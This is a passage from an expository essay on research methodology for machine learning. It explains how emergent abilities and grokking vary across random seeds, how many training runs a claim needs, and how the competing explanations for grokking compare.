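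In one abrupt change across the whole population of models, highly successful addition models appeared once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (heads are the components that pass information between positions in the text). Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity the task requires. In the counting task, single-layer models of every width failed on the longer problems, although they were nearly perfect on problems of the length they had trained on. So there was a real threshold, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

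Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team ran a more realistic test by starting from a finished one, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and questions from the MMLU exam collection. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most models scored near 0% because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the scores formed two clusters, one near 0% and one at or above the guessing level of 25%. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had no cluster near 0%, even when MMLU made up only 10% of the data.

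These runs differed mostly in whether the model answered in the right format. The original Qwen2.5 could already do this, so the experiment is about relearning a skill, which might be more or less random than learning it for the first time.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines ten complete training runs on ordinary text at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, a list of numbers repeats and the model has to supply the final number. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. The training step at which they learned it varied with the seed. The probability of the correct token also jumped, so the sudden improvement wasn't an effect of all-or-nothing scoring.

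The success rate depends on what counts as success. The main result uses a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues repeated the analysis with several prompts, they included only models that got all of them right. Seven models with 410 million parameters met this requirement.

### What this takes from each side of the metric dispute

Zhao and colleagues scored the arithmetic tasks by exact match, so the clusters could have been artifacts of that metric. To check this, they also recorded the loss on the worst token of each answer, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities, and averaged it over the test problems. An average over all tokens would hide most failures, because a model can get nearly every token right and still give a wrong answer. The addition models still formed two clusters, but on the counting task the failing group was more spread out.

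On MMLU, the loss also formed clusters at the 10% mixture. The team used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the observed results are from the closest distribution with a single peak, and found a statistically significant gap (p < 0.001). The training loss of 80 models, by contrast, had one smooth peak. The clusters therefore seem to be specific to certain abilities rather than a general consequence of noise in training.

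These results count against Schaeffer and colleagues' expectation that continuous metrics will smooth out apparent jumps. They also count against the common reading of Wei and colleagues, that a jump appears at the size the ability requires. Each view is still partly right. The probability of success does change smoothly, but it is a property of a population of runs and can't be seen in a single model. Individual models do differ sharply, since each one either has the ability or lacks it. The plain-language summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* concludes that one shouldn't trust a single model to show what models of its size can do.

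Zhao and colleagues also offer an explanation for a pattern that Wei cited against the Stanford team, in which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it improves. When they widened the counting networks, average accuracy fell and then rose, but accuracy among the successful runs improved throughout. The dip came from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded.

The success rate does not always rise smoothly, though. In a third experiment, the team trained small models to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per condition. Average accuracy on unfamiliar sentence structures jumped from near 0% to about 80% when 10% of certain training sentences had a structure that favoured the correct grammatical rule. Since the failing runs scored 0%, the share of successful runs must have jumped too, although smaller steps between mixtures might reveal a gradual climb. A claimed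 threshold in the success rate can therefore be correct, but showing it takes many runs.

### Why an average with an error bar misleads

Researchers who do train several models usually report the mean and standard deviation of the scores. This works well when the scores cluster around one value, but *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of agents trained by reinforcement learning, reports two clusters on its hardest task. About 40% of runs scored near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80, which implies a mean of about 0.52 and a standard deviation of about 0.35. A reader who sees "0.52 ± 0.35" would assume that a typical run gets about half the tasks right, when hardly any run does.

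The study rejects the mean for this reason and reports the average of the middle half of the results, which is 0.56. But that number also falls in the gap between the clusters. The number of runs in each cluster, the average score within each, and a plot of every run would be more informative.

A small number of runs is also poor evidence that two clusters exist. In the same study, the dip test gave p = 0.38 with five runs and p = 0.07 with ten. The paper treats the second result as a rejection of a single peak, although 0.07 is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A separate statistical comparison did favour two clusters.

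The relative size of the clusters is even harder to estimate. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) examined errors in the memory that AI agents write for themselves. The first 15 runs, from three seeds, split 8 to 7 with none in between. In 220 further runs from 44 new seeds, the split was 39 to 173, with 8 in between, so the smaller cluster held about one in five runs rather than nearly half. Runs with the same seed tended to have similar results, and the paper estimates that the first 15 runs gave only about as much information as four independent observations.

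### From a count of runs to a success rate

If the true success rate is p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability p^n. Suppose that all n runs do succeed. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is the value of p at which this outcome would have had only a 5% chance:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
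| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

Three successes in three runs are compatible with an ability that most runs fail to acquire, though many papers would present them as a replicated result. The ten successes at 410 million parameters in the study by Baherwani and colleagues are compatible with a success rate as low as 74%.

If all n runs fail, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This matters for claims of absence, because ten failures in ten runs cannot rule out a success rate of one quarter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, applies the same reasoning to a condition with no successes in eight runs, using a slightly more cautious two-sided interval to get an upper limit of 0.369. It also warns against treating its 200 test questions as 200 seeds. More questions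 give a more precise score for the models already trained, but don't show how models trained from other seeds would perform.

When some runs succeed and others fail, a standard choice is the Wilson interval. If q is the observed share of successes and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is

[q + z²/(2n) ± z·√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Seven successes in 10 runs give a 95% Wilson interval of 0.40 to 0.89 for the success rate, and 70 in 100 give 0.60 to 0.78. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many runs.

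### Comparing two conditions

Emergence claims usually compare model sizes, and comparisons need more runs. If two sizes have success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed at each size is approximately

n ≈ 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, telling 0.5 from 0.9 takes about 17 runs per size (exact tests for small samples need a few more), telling 0.5 from 0.7 takes about 90, and telling 0.5 from 0.6 takes about 385. In the five-size example above, a researcher would need between 59 and 90 runs per size to distinguish neighbouring sizes reliably.

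Three runs per size can never be enough for this kind of test. The most extreme outcome is that all three larger models succeed and all three smaller ones fail. Three successes can be distributed among six runs in 20 ways, and two of these put all the successes at one size, so chance alone would produce a complete split with a probability of 0.10.

Recording only success or failure discards information, so comparisons need more runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) calculated how many seeds would be needed for agents that learn tasks in small grid worlds. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take 11 seeds for the average final score, but 93 for the share of seeds that acquire the task. A graded score is therefore the better choice when the runs form one cluster. If they form two, the average has the problem described earlier, and the larger number of runs may be unavoidable.

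Pairing can reduce the number of training runs needed. Researchers train both conditions with the same seeds and analyse the difference within each pair. If a seed that does well in one condition also tends to do well in the other, subtraction removes the variation they share. A graded score then needs about 7.85 · (s/Δ)² pairs, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. That is eight pairs when s equals Δ and 32 when s is twice Δ. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating s from a pilot of about ten seeds.

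*Learned, Then Lost* (2026), a preregistered study of what a single example does to a model during training, ran each of its four conditions with the same eight seeds, for a total of 32 runs. Pairing runs by seed suits comparisons between data sets or training methods, but it helps little when comparing model sizes, because the same seed gives models of different sizes unrelated starting parameters.

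### Why there is no universal number

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to derive the number of seeds from acceptable error rates in deep reinforcement learning, where results are notoriously variable. It gives a procedure because the right number depends on the claim. A single success is enough to show that a model of a given size can acquire an ability, but showing that at least 90% of runs acquire it requires 29 successes in 29 runs. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026), a study of small models trained to imitate larger ones, used three to six seeds per condition and found that some runs collapsed. It correctly concludes that this is enough to establish that collapse happens but not how often.

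The number of training runs needed also depends on where the variation comes from. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator with 25 seeds and found that scores varied more between training runs than between repeated evaluations of the same model. Only more training runs could average out that variation. *Memory or a Clock?*, however, used only 64 test maps. For one of its agents, the researchers would have needed more maps to estimate the average score to within five points, no matter how many seeds they used.

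Researchers need to fix the number of runs before they see the results. If they keep adding seeds until a result becomes significant, they will eventually get a significant result by luck. *Natural Ungrokking* therefore forbids new seeds once a verdict is known. Its rule for a positive verdict is weaker. It requires the behaviour in only two of three seeds, so a behaviour that occurs in half of all runs would have a 50% chance of passing.

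The choice of seeds matters too, because a researcher could train 40 models and report the best 20. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of legal text classification, ruled this out by computing its 18 main seeds from the digital fingerprint of an earlier preregistration. Anyone can repeat the calculation to check the seeds.

Researchers also need rules for failed training runs and inconclusive tests. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of how readable a network's parameters are, trained eight language models the same way, and three never reached normal quality. The researchers separated these three by prediction error alone, before computing any measure of readability, and still reported their results. The order was important because the failed models looked more readable than the good ones. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026), one of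 three new seeds met the declared standard for replication. Another fell short because too few cases qualified for one of the tests, although its other main predictions held. The paper counted that seed as a failure to replicate, which is the stricter choice.

### Testing on fresh seeds

Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, show that a pattern from one seed can look convincing. For a competition in which models decide which of three statements about an image is true, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four different amounts of data, from 2,000 to 3,000 examples, always with seed 42. The error rate seemed to fall as the number of examples grew to 2,600. After the competition, they repeated the training at all four sizes with three new seeds.

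| Training examples | Seed 42 | Seed 13 | Seed 73 | Seed 101 | Mean of the three new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 3.97% |
| 2,348 | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.03% |
| 2,600 | 3.5% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 4.07% |
| 3,000 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 4.07% |

The new averages are flat. Yet with seed 42, the improvement from 2,000 to 2,348 examples had looked statistically sound, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. That interval accounted only for chance in which questions were in the test, not for chance variation between training runs, which can be larger. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), scores varied between training runs about twice as much as expected from the usual error bar for a 1,000-question test. Hoque and Hossain add that three seeds per size can exclude only large effects, so more data may still help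 a little.

Fresh seeds are also useful when researchers have to look at some runs before they know what to measure. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, studied networks that learn addition modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. Such networks can show grokking, meaning that they generalize long after fitting their training data. They asked whether the network's weight matrices become simpler before or after the network generalizes. They measured simplicity by effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a matrix uses.

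The researchers used seeds 0–14 to decide how to measure the timing. For example, they ignored the first 4,000 steps, when effective rank falls whether or not the network later generalizes. In these runs, the steepest fall in effective rank came on average 964 steps after test accuracy reached 95%. They trained seeds 15–29 only after settling on the method, and the average delay in those runs was 850 steps. The fall came after the 95% mark in 14 runs and exactly at it in the fifteenth. If "before" and "after" were equally likely, the chance of all 14 coming after would be 1 in 16,384.

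Mehendale and Chopra also report every test they ran on held-out seeds and tasks, including one that was no longer significant after correction for multiple testing. As a further check, they examined seven networks that fitted their training data but never generalized. The effective rank of these networks fell by 15–23% after step 4,000, compared with about 60% in the networks that generalized.

This design separates exploratory from confirmatory runs, and preregistering the measure would strengthen it. *Natural Ungrokking* went further by setting aside three replication seeds before training them and registering predictions for these runs before anyone had evaluated them. But new seeds protect only against the luck of particular runs. A programming error or a peculiarity of arithmetic modulo 97 would affect all 30 seeds.

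### What repeated training costs

The most thorough studies use small networks. Each of Zhao and colleagues' counting runs took at most two hours on a single A100 graphics processor, and each addition run took at most six. The runs for all the sizes they list took no more than about 25,000 processor-hours in total. A larger model can be studied with less computation by resetting part of it and retraining, as they did with 80 copies of Qwen2.5. But the copies take most of their parameters from the same original run, so they may vary less than 80 models trained from scratch would.

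Another option is to train a set of models once and let many researchers use it. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to an existing collection of language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. The team released about 7,000 copies saved at different points in training, and Baherwani and colleagues later analysed these models. Cost limited the collection to models with at most 410 million parameters. Earlier collections include 25 versions of the language model BERT and ten of GPT-2. Another team trained ten 7-billion-parameter models but has not released them.

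Van der Wal and colleagues describe training as largely stable, with only two outliers among the 50 runs, both at the largest size. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that abilities appear at random, because the two studies measured different things. Van der Wal and colleagues mainly compared average accuracy on broad benchmarks. When they compared individual answers, agreement between models that differed only in their seed was about halfway between chance and perfect. Models with similar averages can therefore have different abilities. Average scores can also vary between runs of larger models. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters had very different benchmark scores, and much of this variation remained when the order of the training data was the same.

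In practice, researchers do fewer runs as models grow. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) used three to five seeds per size for its specialised models up to 64 million parameters, but one to three for those with 163 million or 431 million. *ReScraper* (2026), which compares ways of cleaning web text for training, measured the variation between seeds only at its smallest size, 400 million parameters, and describes this as common practice. That may be adequate for comparing average scores, but it is risky for an emergence claim because the variation can change with size. In Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment, the three-layer models had a single peak at around 70% accuracy, while the six-layer models split into a large group at 100% and a smaller one at 0%. A researcher who had measured the variation only in the smaller models would not have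 expected that split.

Researchers who cannot repeat every run can still choose which ones to repeat. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used about 1.07 trillion tokens for its experiments with 3-billion-parameter models alone, so most of its results come from single runs. It added two seeds for the configuration its conclusions depend on most. For an emergence claim, the extra runs belong at the sizes just below and just above the reported jump. With four new runs at each size, the minimum for a significant result, all the smaller models must fail and all the larger ones must succeed. Even then, the result would show only that the success rates differ. By the formulas above, the success rate could still be as high as 0.53 at the smaller size and as low as 0.47 at the larger.

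## Telling a robust phenomenon from a disputed explanation: grokking

Extra training runs can show that a phenomenon is real, but not why it happens. Grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data, is an example. Researchers have reproduced it many times since 2022, but they still disagree about its cause and the conditions it needs.

### The original result

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to complete tables of mathematical operations. In their best-known example, division modulo 97, they presented each number as an arbitrary symbol, trained the network on half the table and tested it on the rest.

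The network fitted the half of the data it was trained on in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. The test loss, a continuous measure, got worse until about step 100,000 and then improved, so the delay is not an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring.

This curve was deliberately extreme. To emphasise how late generalization can begin, the team had switched off weight decay, which shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every step. Most of their other experiments used weight decay, and they found that it more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives they tried.

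Power and colleagues also reported that the long delay was typical only near the smallest amount of data from which the network could learn the operation. With more data, training and test accuracy rose closer together. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalized within its training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

### How far others have reproduced it

Small transformers that learn modular addition with weight decay grok reliably. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports grokking with all five seeds, and also with other architectures and prime moduli. In Mehendale and Chopra's experiments, 29 of 30 runs grokked. Those 29 had fitted their training data by step 250 but reached 95% test accuracy only between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The remaining run had not generalized when training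 stopped at step 25,000.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tried 384 combinations of settings on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simpler networks without attention. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 (83%) passed 95% test accuracy. The share with long delays is smaller, because the 297 include runs in which test accuracy followed training accuracy by only about 100 steps.

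Other researchers have found grokking beyond arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced it on image, language and molecule tasks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, two statistical methods that don't use neural networks. These results show that grokking can occur in many settings, but not how often it occurs when nobody is trying to produce it.

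### Six explanations and what each predicts

**Gradual circuit formation.** Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that a one-layer transformer had learned for addition modulo 113. The network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It uses several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, each unit is a rotation of k/113 of a full turn. The network's score for a candidate answer c is then roughly

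score(c) ≈ Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the cosine for each equals 1 for the correct answer. An answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998 at the first frequency but −0.99 at the second. If all five frequencies count equally, its total is about 1.4, against 5 for the correct answer.

The team then measured the network's performance throughout training when they kept only these frequencies and when they removed only them. For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorized answers. Then, until about step 9,400, the circular method grew steadily while test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy jumped only in the last phase, as weight decay removed the memorized answers. If the method had not grown before the jump, this account would have been wrong. Mehendale and Chopra repeated the measurement on their 29 transformers. On average, the loss with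 only the key frequencies had fallen halfway about 2,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95%.

So test accuracy can jump abruptly during grokking even though the network changes gradually inside. But the key frequencies come from the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues say they could not have predicted when the jump would occur.

The weight norm is the overall size of a network's weights. Liu and colleagues argue that training loss is low for any sufficiently large norm, while test loss is low only within an intermediate range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly, but it generalizes only after its norm has shrunk into that range. Holding the norm fixed outside the range should prevent grokking.

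Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, turned a version of this idea into a formula:

delay ≈ log(V_fit / V*) / (2κηλ)

V_fit is the squared norm when the network has just fitted its training data, V* is the squared norm at which it generalizes, η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and κ is a correction for the training algorithm. They estimated κ and V* from one combination of settings and used them to predict 26 runs with other settings. The average error was 17.7%, about the same as the variation between identical runs. In six further runs, they either froze the norm or removed weight decay once the network had fitted its data. None of the six grokked, while all three ordinary runs did. They conclude that grokking requires the norm to shrink and the weights to change direction.

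Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that two mechanisms, or circuits, compete within the network, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. The generalizing circuit takes longer to learn but can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours it. The theory implies that a network that has learned to generalize should lose that ability if it continues training on too little data.

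In 2024 Kumar and colleagues described grokking as a shift from "lazy" training, in which the network fits the data with roughly the features it started with, to "rich" training, in which it learns new features suited to the task. On this view, most feature learning should come after the network has fitted its training data. But a proof by Truong and colleagues assumes that the features have already formed by then. Measuring how much the features have changed by that point would help to distinguish the two accounts.

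In 2022 Thilak and colleagues linked grokking to "slingshots", bursts of optimizer instability that show up as spikes in the loss. If slingshots were the general cause of grokking, networks without them should not grok, but Varma and colleagues saw grokking without slingshots in most of their experiments. Slingshots may still matter in training without weight decay, the case Thilak and colleagues stressed.

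**Softmax collapse.** The softmax is the formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities. In 2025 Prieto and colleagues showed that without weight decay or a similar constraint, the scores can grow so large that rounding breaks this formula. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 1 + 0.00000001 comes out as exactly 1, so a small remaining error can vanish and leave the network with nothing to learn from. This explains why some networks never grok, not why others grok late. If this explanation is right, better arithmetic should restore grokking without weight decay, and Prieto and colleagues did restore it with a more stable version of the formula.

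### Which explanations compete

Several of these accounts are compatible because they explain different things. The circles describe what the network learns, efficiency is a reason for weight decay to favour it, and softmax collapse can stop the process. Varma and colleagues also regard the weight-norm results as consistent with their theory. They suggest that large initial weights slow the learning of the generalizing circuit on ordinary tasks, while something else slows it in modular arithmetic.

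The main conflict is over whether weight decay is necessary. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without some form of regularization, meaning a constraint such as weight decay that discourages complicated solutions. Yet the best-known curve of Power and colleagues came from a network without weight decay. Mehendale and Chopra trained MLPs in which it hardly mattered: the average onset was step 12,700 with no weight decay and step 13,400 with a weight decay of 0.1. (The delay in these networks was fairly short, since they had fitted about 98% of their training data by step 8,000.)

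Weight decay can therefore be the main driver in one kind of network and almost irrelevant in another. The experiments rule out some universal claims, such as "grokking requires slingshots" or "grokking requires weight decay", but they don't show that all cases of grokking share one cause.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory of Varma and colleagues deserves a closer look because they used it to predict behaviour that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. They start from the quantity that training minimises:

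total loss = prediction loss + α · ½‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ is the weight norm and α sets the strength of weight decay. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores for the right answers with a small norm. Memorizing more examples requires a larger norm, while a general rule for addition requires the same norm however many examples there are. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorizing is more efficient and above which generalizing is.

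The team checked this premise first. They trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize, and others on enough data to generalize. The norm needed for a given score rose with dataset size in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the generalizing ones.

The next experiment tested for ungrokking. Networks that had learned addition modulo 113 from all 12,769 sums were trained further on a small subset of them. The theory predicted that test accuracy would collapse if the subset was below the critical size, and that this threshold would not depend on the strength of weight decay. Both predictions held for addition, and the threshold was also independent of weight decay on most of nine other tasks.

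Ungrokking is strong evidence because other theories give no reason to expect it. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, Varma argued that if grokking were just a matter of finding the right representation, removing data should not undo it, since the network has already found that representation. Ungrokking is also more specific than ordinary catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning new material, because in ungrokking the network sees nothing new.

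The paper's conclusion calls these "surprising advance predictions", but the paper gives no date for them, no registered record and no result that would have led the team to abandon the theory. Readers have to trust that the predictions came before the results. In the interview with AXRP, Varma first said that the theory could predict the exact dataset size at which ungrokking occurs. When the host questioned this, he agreed that it predicts a sharp threshold but not its location. A dated record would have removed that ambiguity. He was careful about another result, calling the slower grokking under weaker weight decay a "retrodiction" because earlier work had already shown it.

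Semi-grokking, a late rise to only middling accuracy, was a much weaker test of the theory. Near the critical dataset size, the theory allowed the two circuits to share the network and produce semi-grokking, but it also allowed one circuit to dominate, so no result could have refuted it. The paper acknowledges that the theory does not strictly imply semi-grokking. The team trained networks with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050, and at least 6 of the 200 runs clearly showed semi-grokking. These runs establish that it can happen, but do little to support the theory over its rivals.

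The threshold was also hard to locate. Rohin Shah, one of the lead authors, said in Arize AI's *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* that the team had estimated it at 500 to 1,000 examples by comparing the norms of the two kinds of network. In the ungrokking experiments, networks reached about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, but one semi-grokking run needed about 2,000 for the same accuracy. The paper concludes in an appendix that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the course of training affects which circuits the network finds.

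Shah also told Arize AI that the spikes in test accuracy, which the paper had described as peculiar to semi-grokking, probably came from a bug in the plotting code. The team had noticed these spikes in the results rather than predicted them.

Varma and colleagues say their theory's biggest limitation is its reliance on weight decay. They suggest that when weight decay is absent, some other pressure in training favours efficient circuits. This addition to the theory meets Popper's standard because it leads to a new prediction, that networks which grok without weight decay should also ungrok on small subsets. Varma agreed with this prediction in the AXRP interview, but cautioned that dataset size might not always be the right thing to vary. Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs would be a natural place to test it.

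### The same seed on a different computer

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) looks mainly at the conditions for grokking. Ootani used a two-layer transformer with 11,856 parameters, small enough to retrain hundreds of times. Its developers had already trained it on a little web text, and Ootani trained it further on arithmetic with single-digit answers, such as (a + b) modulo 10. A run counted as grokked if its best accuracy on unseen questions reached 70%.

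Weight decay had a large effect on how often runs grokked. With 80% of the sums in the training data, 20% of runs grokked at a weight decay of 0, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0. Ootani reports ten seeds per setting, which cannot produce a rate of 27%, but that figure matches a larger experiment at the same weight decay, in which 81 of 300 runs grokked.

The zero at a weight decay of 1.0 also needs careful interpretation, because the average best accuracy there was 0.02, below the 0.10 expected from guessing among ten digits. These networks seem to have failed to learn the task at all. A validity gate requiring every run to fit its training data first would have marked them unscoreable instead of counting them as failures to grok. The same weight decay is standard in the transformer experiments described above, and nearly all of Kataria's MLPs grokked at that value or higher.

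Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0. Changing the number of processor threads changes the order of addition. Ootani trained a model from each of 300 random seeds twice, once with one thread and once with four. Both runs for a seed used the same data, data order and initial weights.

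Switching from one thread to four changed whether the model grokked for 49 of the 300 seeds. Of these, 21 grokked only with one thread and 28 only with four, so the overall rate hardly changed (74 seeds grokked with one thread and 81 with four). If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 39% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference in rates runs from 6.9 percentage points higher with four threads to 2.2 points higher with one. Sixteen threads gave exactly the same results as four.

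A second experiment compared a CPU with a GPU, using 100 seeds and a weight decay of 0.1. In total, 86 seeds succeeded on the CPU and 85 on the GPU, but 19 seeds had different outcomes on the two devices. So nine of the 14 seeds that failed on the CPU succeeded on the GPU, and failure on one device was a poor predictor of the same seed's outcome on the other. By contrast, only 28 of 226 failures became successes when the thread count changed.

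A seed therefore identifies a run only when the hardware and software settings are also specified. A laboratory that reruns a published seed on another machine may get the opposite result even if neither side made a mistake. The overall rate is a better target for replication, though intervals this wide still can't rule out a real shift of several percentage points.

### Three stories that did not survive

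Ootani also describes three conclusions that early observations suggested and later controls overturned. Two of these were that changing the number of threads lowered the success rate from 95% to 55%, and that the GPU suppressed grokking, with 45% success compared with 95% on the CPU. Both effects disappeared when Ootani ran paired comparisons across many seeds.

The third was that the model had hit a "wall" on a harder task, (a·b + c·d) modulo 10. Ootani attributes this, like the others, to an accident of the seed, but that seems wrong because the model failed in all 10 runs. It failed when the training set contained about 8% of all possible questions, and learned the task almost perfectly when the training set contained 40%. Running more seeds under the original conditions would only have strengthened the impression that the model could not learn the task. A claim that a model cannot learn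 something therefore has to specify the range of conditions tested as well as the number of runs.

In the study's example curves, training accuracy was never far ahead of test accuracy, so the "grok rate" mostly measures whether a network generalizes, not whether it does so late. The 70% threshold may also be too low for addition. Varma and colleagues note that networks can memorize a + b and b + a as the same fact. If the 80 training sums were chosen at random from the 100 possible, a network that did this would get about 73% of the unseen sums right without having learned to add. Raising the threshold to 80% lowers the grok rate at a weight decay of 0.1 from 90% to 70%, although the overall pattern remains.

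Ootani acknowledges that the evidence comes from one tiny architecture, arithmetic with at most ten possible answers, one kind of CPU calculation and one GPU. In a larger network, rounding differences might average out, so the study doesn't show that a sixth of large training runs would flip with the thread count.

### Looking for the circle

Ootani also used the tiny model to examine the mechanism, training 42 networks on addition modulo 7 and 42 on addition modulo 10, then looking for the circles that Nanda and colleagues had found. The embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent each digit, did not form a clean circle, and how close they came to one was essentially unrelated to how well the network generalized.

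The networks' outputs were more periodic when they generalized well. Ootani rightly gives this little weight, because the correct answers repeat every 7 or 10 steps, so any network that gets them right will produce periodic outputs.

The missing circle counts against the idea that all grokking networks store numbers in this way, but it doesn't show that Nanda and colleagues misread their network. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports grokking even with random embeddings frozen throughout training, so the useful structure can form elsewhere in the network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes in its survey of earlier work that different architectures and settings lead to different circuits and different numbers of frequencies.

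The choice of mathematical tool can also hide a pattern. Researchers had thought that networks learning modular multiplication used nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier method than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of a transform suited to addition. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of one particular number, so multiplying amounts to adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which equals 5. A transform based on these exponents shows that only a few frequencies matter and that the network uses a version of the clock method. A prediction about mechanism should therefore specify the part of the network and the transform, just as a prediction about performance should specify the metric.

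### How much grokking time varies between seeds

Recent measurements differ greatly in how much the seed alone changes the time a network takes to grok.

| Study | Networks | Variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mehendale and Chopra | 29 one-layer transformers | From step 6,500 to step 21,000 |
| Mehendale and Chopra | 15 MLPs | 12,633 ± 297 steps |
| Kataria | MLPs, 10 settings with 5 seeds each | Standard deviation typically 8% of the mean, at most 18% |
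| Truong and colleagues | Mostly one-layer transformers | About 20% between identical runs |
| Ootani | 10 runs of the 11,856-parameter model | From about epoch 320 to epoch 760 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The first two rows come from the same team and the same task, addition modulo 97. The standard deviation of the time to grok was about 2% of the mean in the MLPs, while the slowest transformer took three times as long as the fastest. If a researcher changed one setting and a single transformer then took twice as long to grok, the seed could easily be responsible, but the same difference in an MLP would be hard to attribute to chance.

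Kataria used one seed per combination of settings in the main study. This is reasonable for finding broad trends, because the delay varied about a thousandfold across settings. It is riskier near the boundary between grokking and not grokking, where the 18% figure comes from, because chance can decide whether a run there succeeds before training stops.

### What criteria written in 2022 could have settled

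Grokking itself would have passed a demanding test. Power and colleagues could have written: "We will withdraw the claim if fewer than eight of ten new transformers, trained with weight decay on 30% of the sums, take at least ten times as long to reach 95% test accuracy as to reach 99% training accuracy." In Mehendale and Chopra's later runs, 29 of 30 transformers took at least 26 times as long.

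A criterion for grokking without weight decay would have needed a fixed number of training steps. The original network showed little improvement before step 100,000, while the main runs of Nanda and colleagues lasted 40,000 steps. Without a stated limit, anyone can dismiss a failure by saying the network would have grokked eventually, much as defenders of the scaling hypothesis can always ask for a larger model.

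Criteria could also have shown which conditions carry over from one set-up to another. The claim that less data means a longer delay has held up well, but the size of the effect has not. Power and colleagues found that, when training on about 25–30% of the data, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. Under Kataria's fitted formula, in which time scales as the data fraction to the power −2.04, going from 30% to 29% adds only about 7%. The tasks and networks differ, so neither figure is necessarily wrong, but a numerical prediction would have failed in one of the two settings, as would any universal recommendation of a weight decay of 1.0.

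Researchers could test fewer claims about the cause of grokking in 2022. They could not have registered a prediction about the five key frequencies before anyone had found the circular method. But they could have immediately tested claims that grokking requires a particular condition. The original curve already refuted the claim that it always needs weight decay. Supporters of the weight-norm explanation could have promised to narrow it if networks still grokked with the weight norm held fixed, and then run the experiment that Truong and colleagues published four years later.

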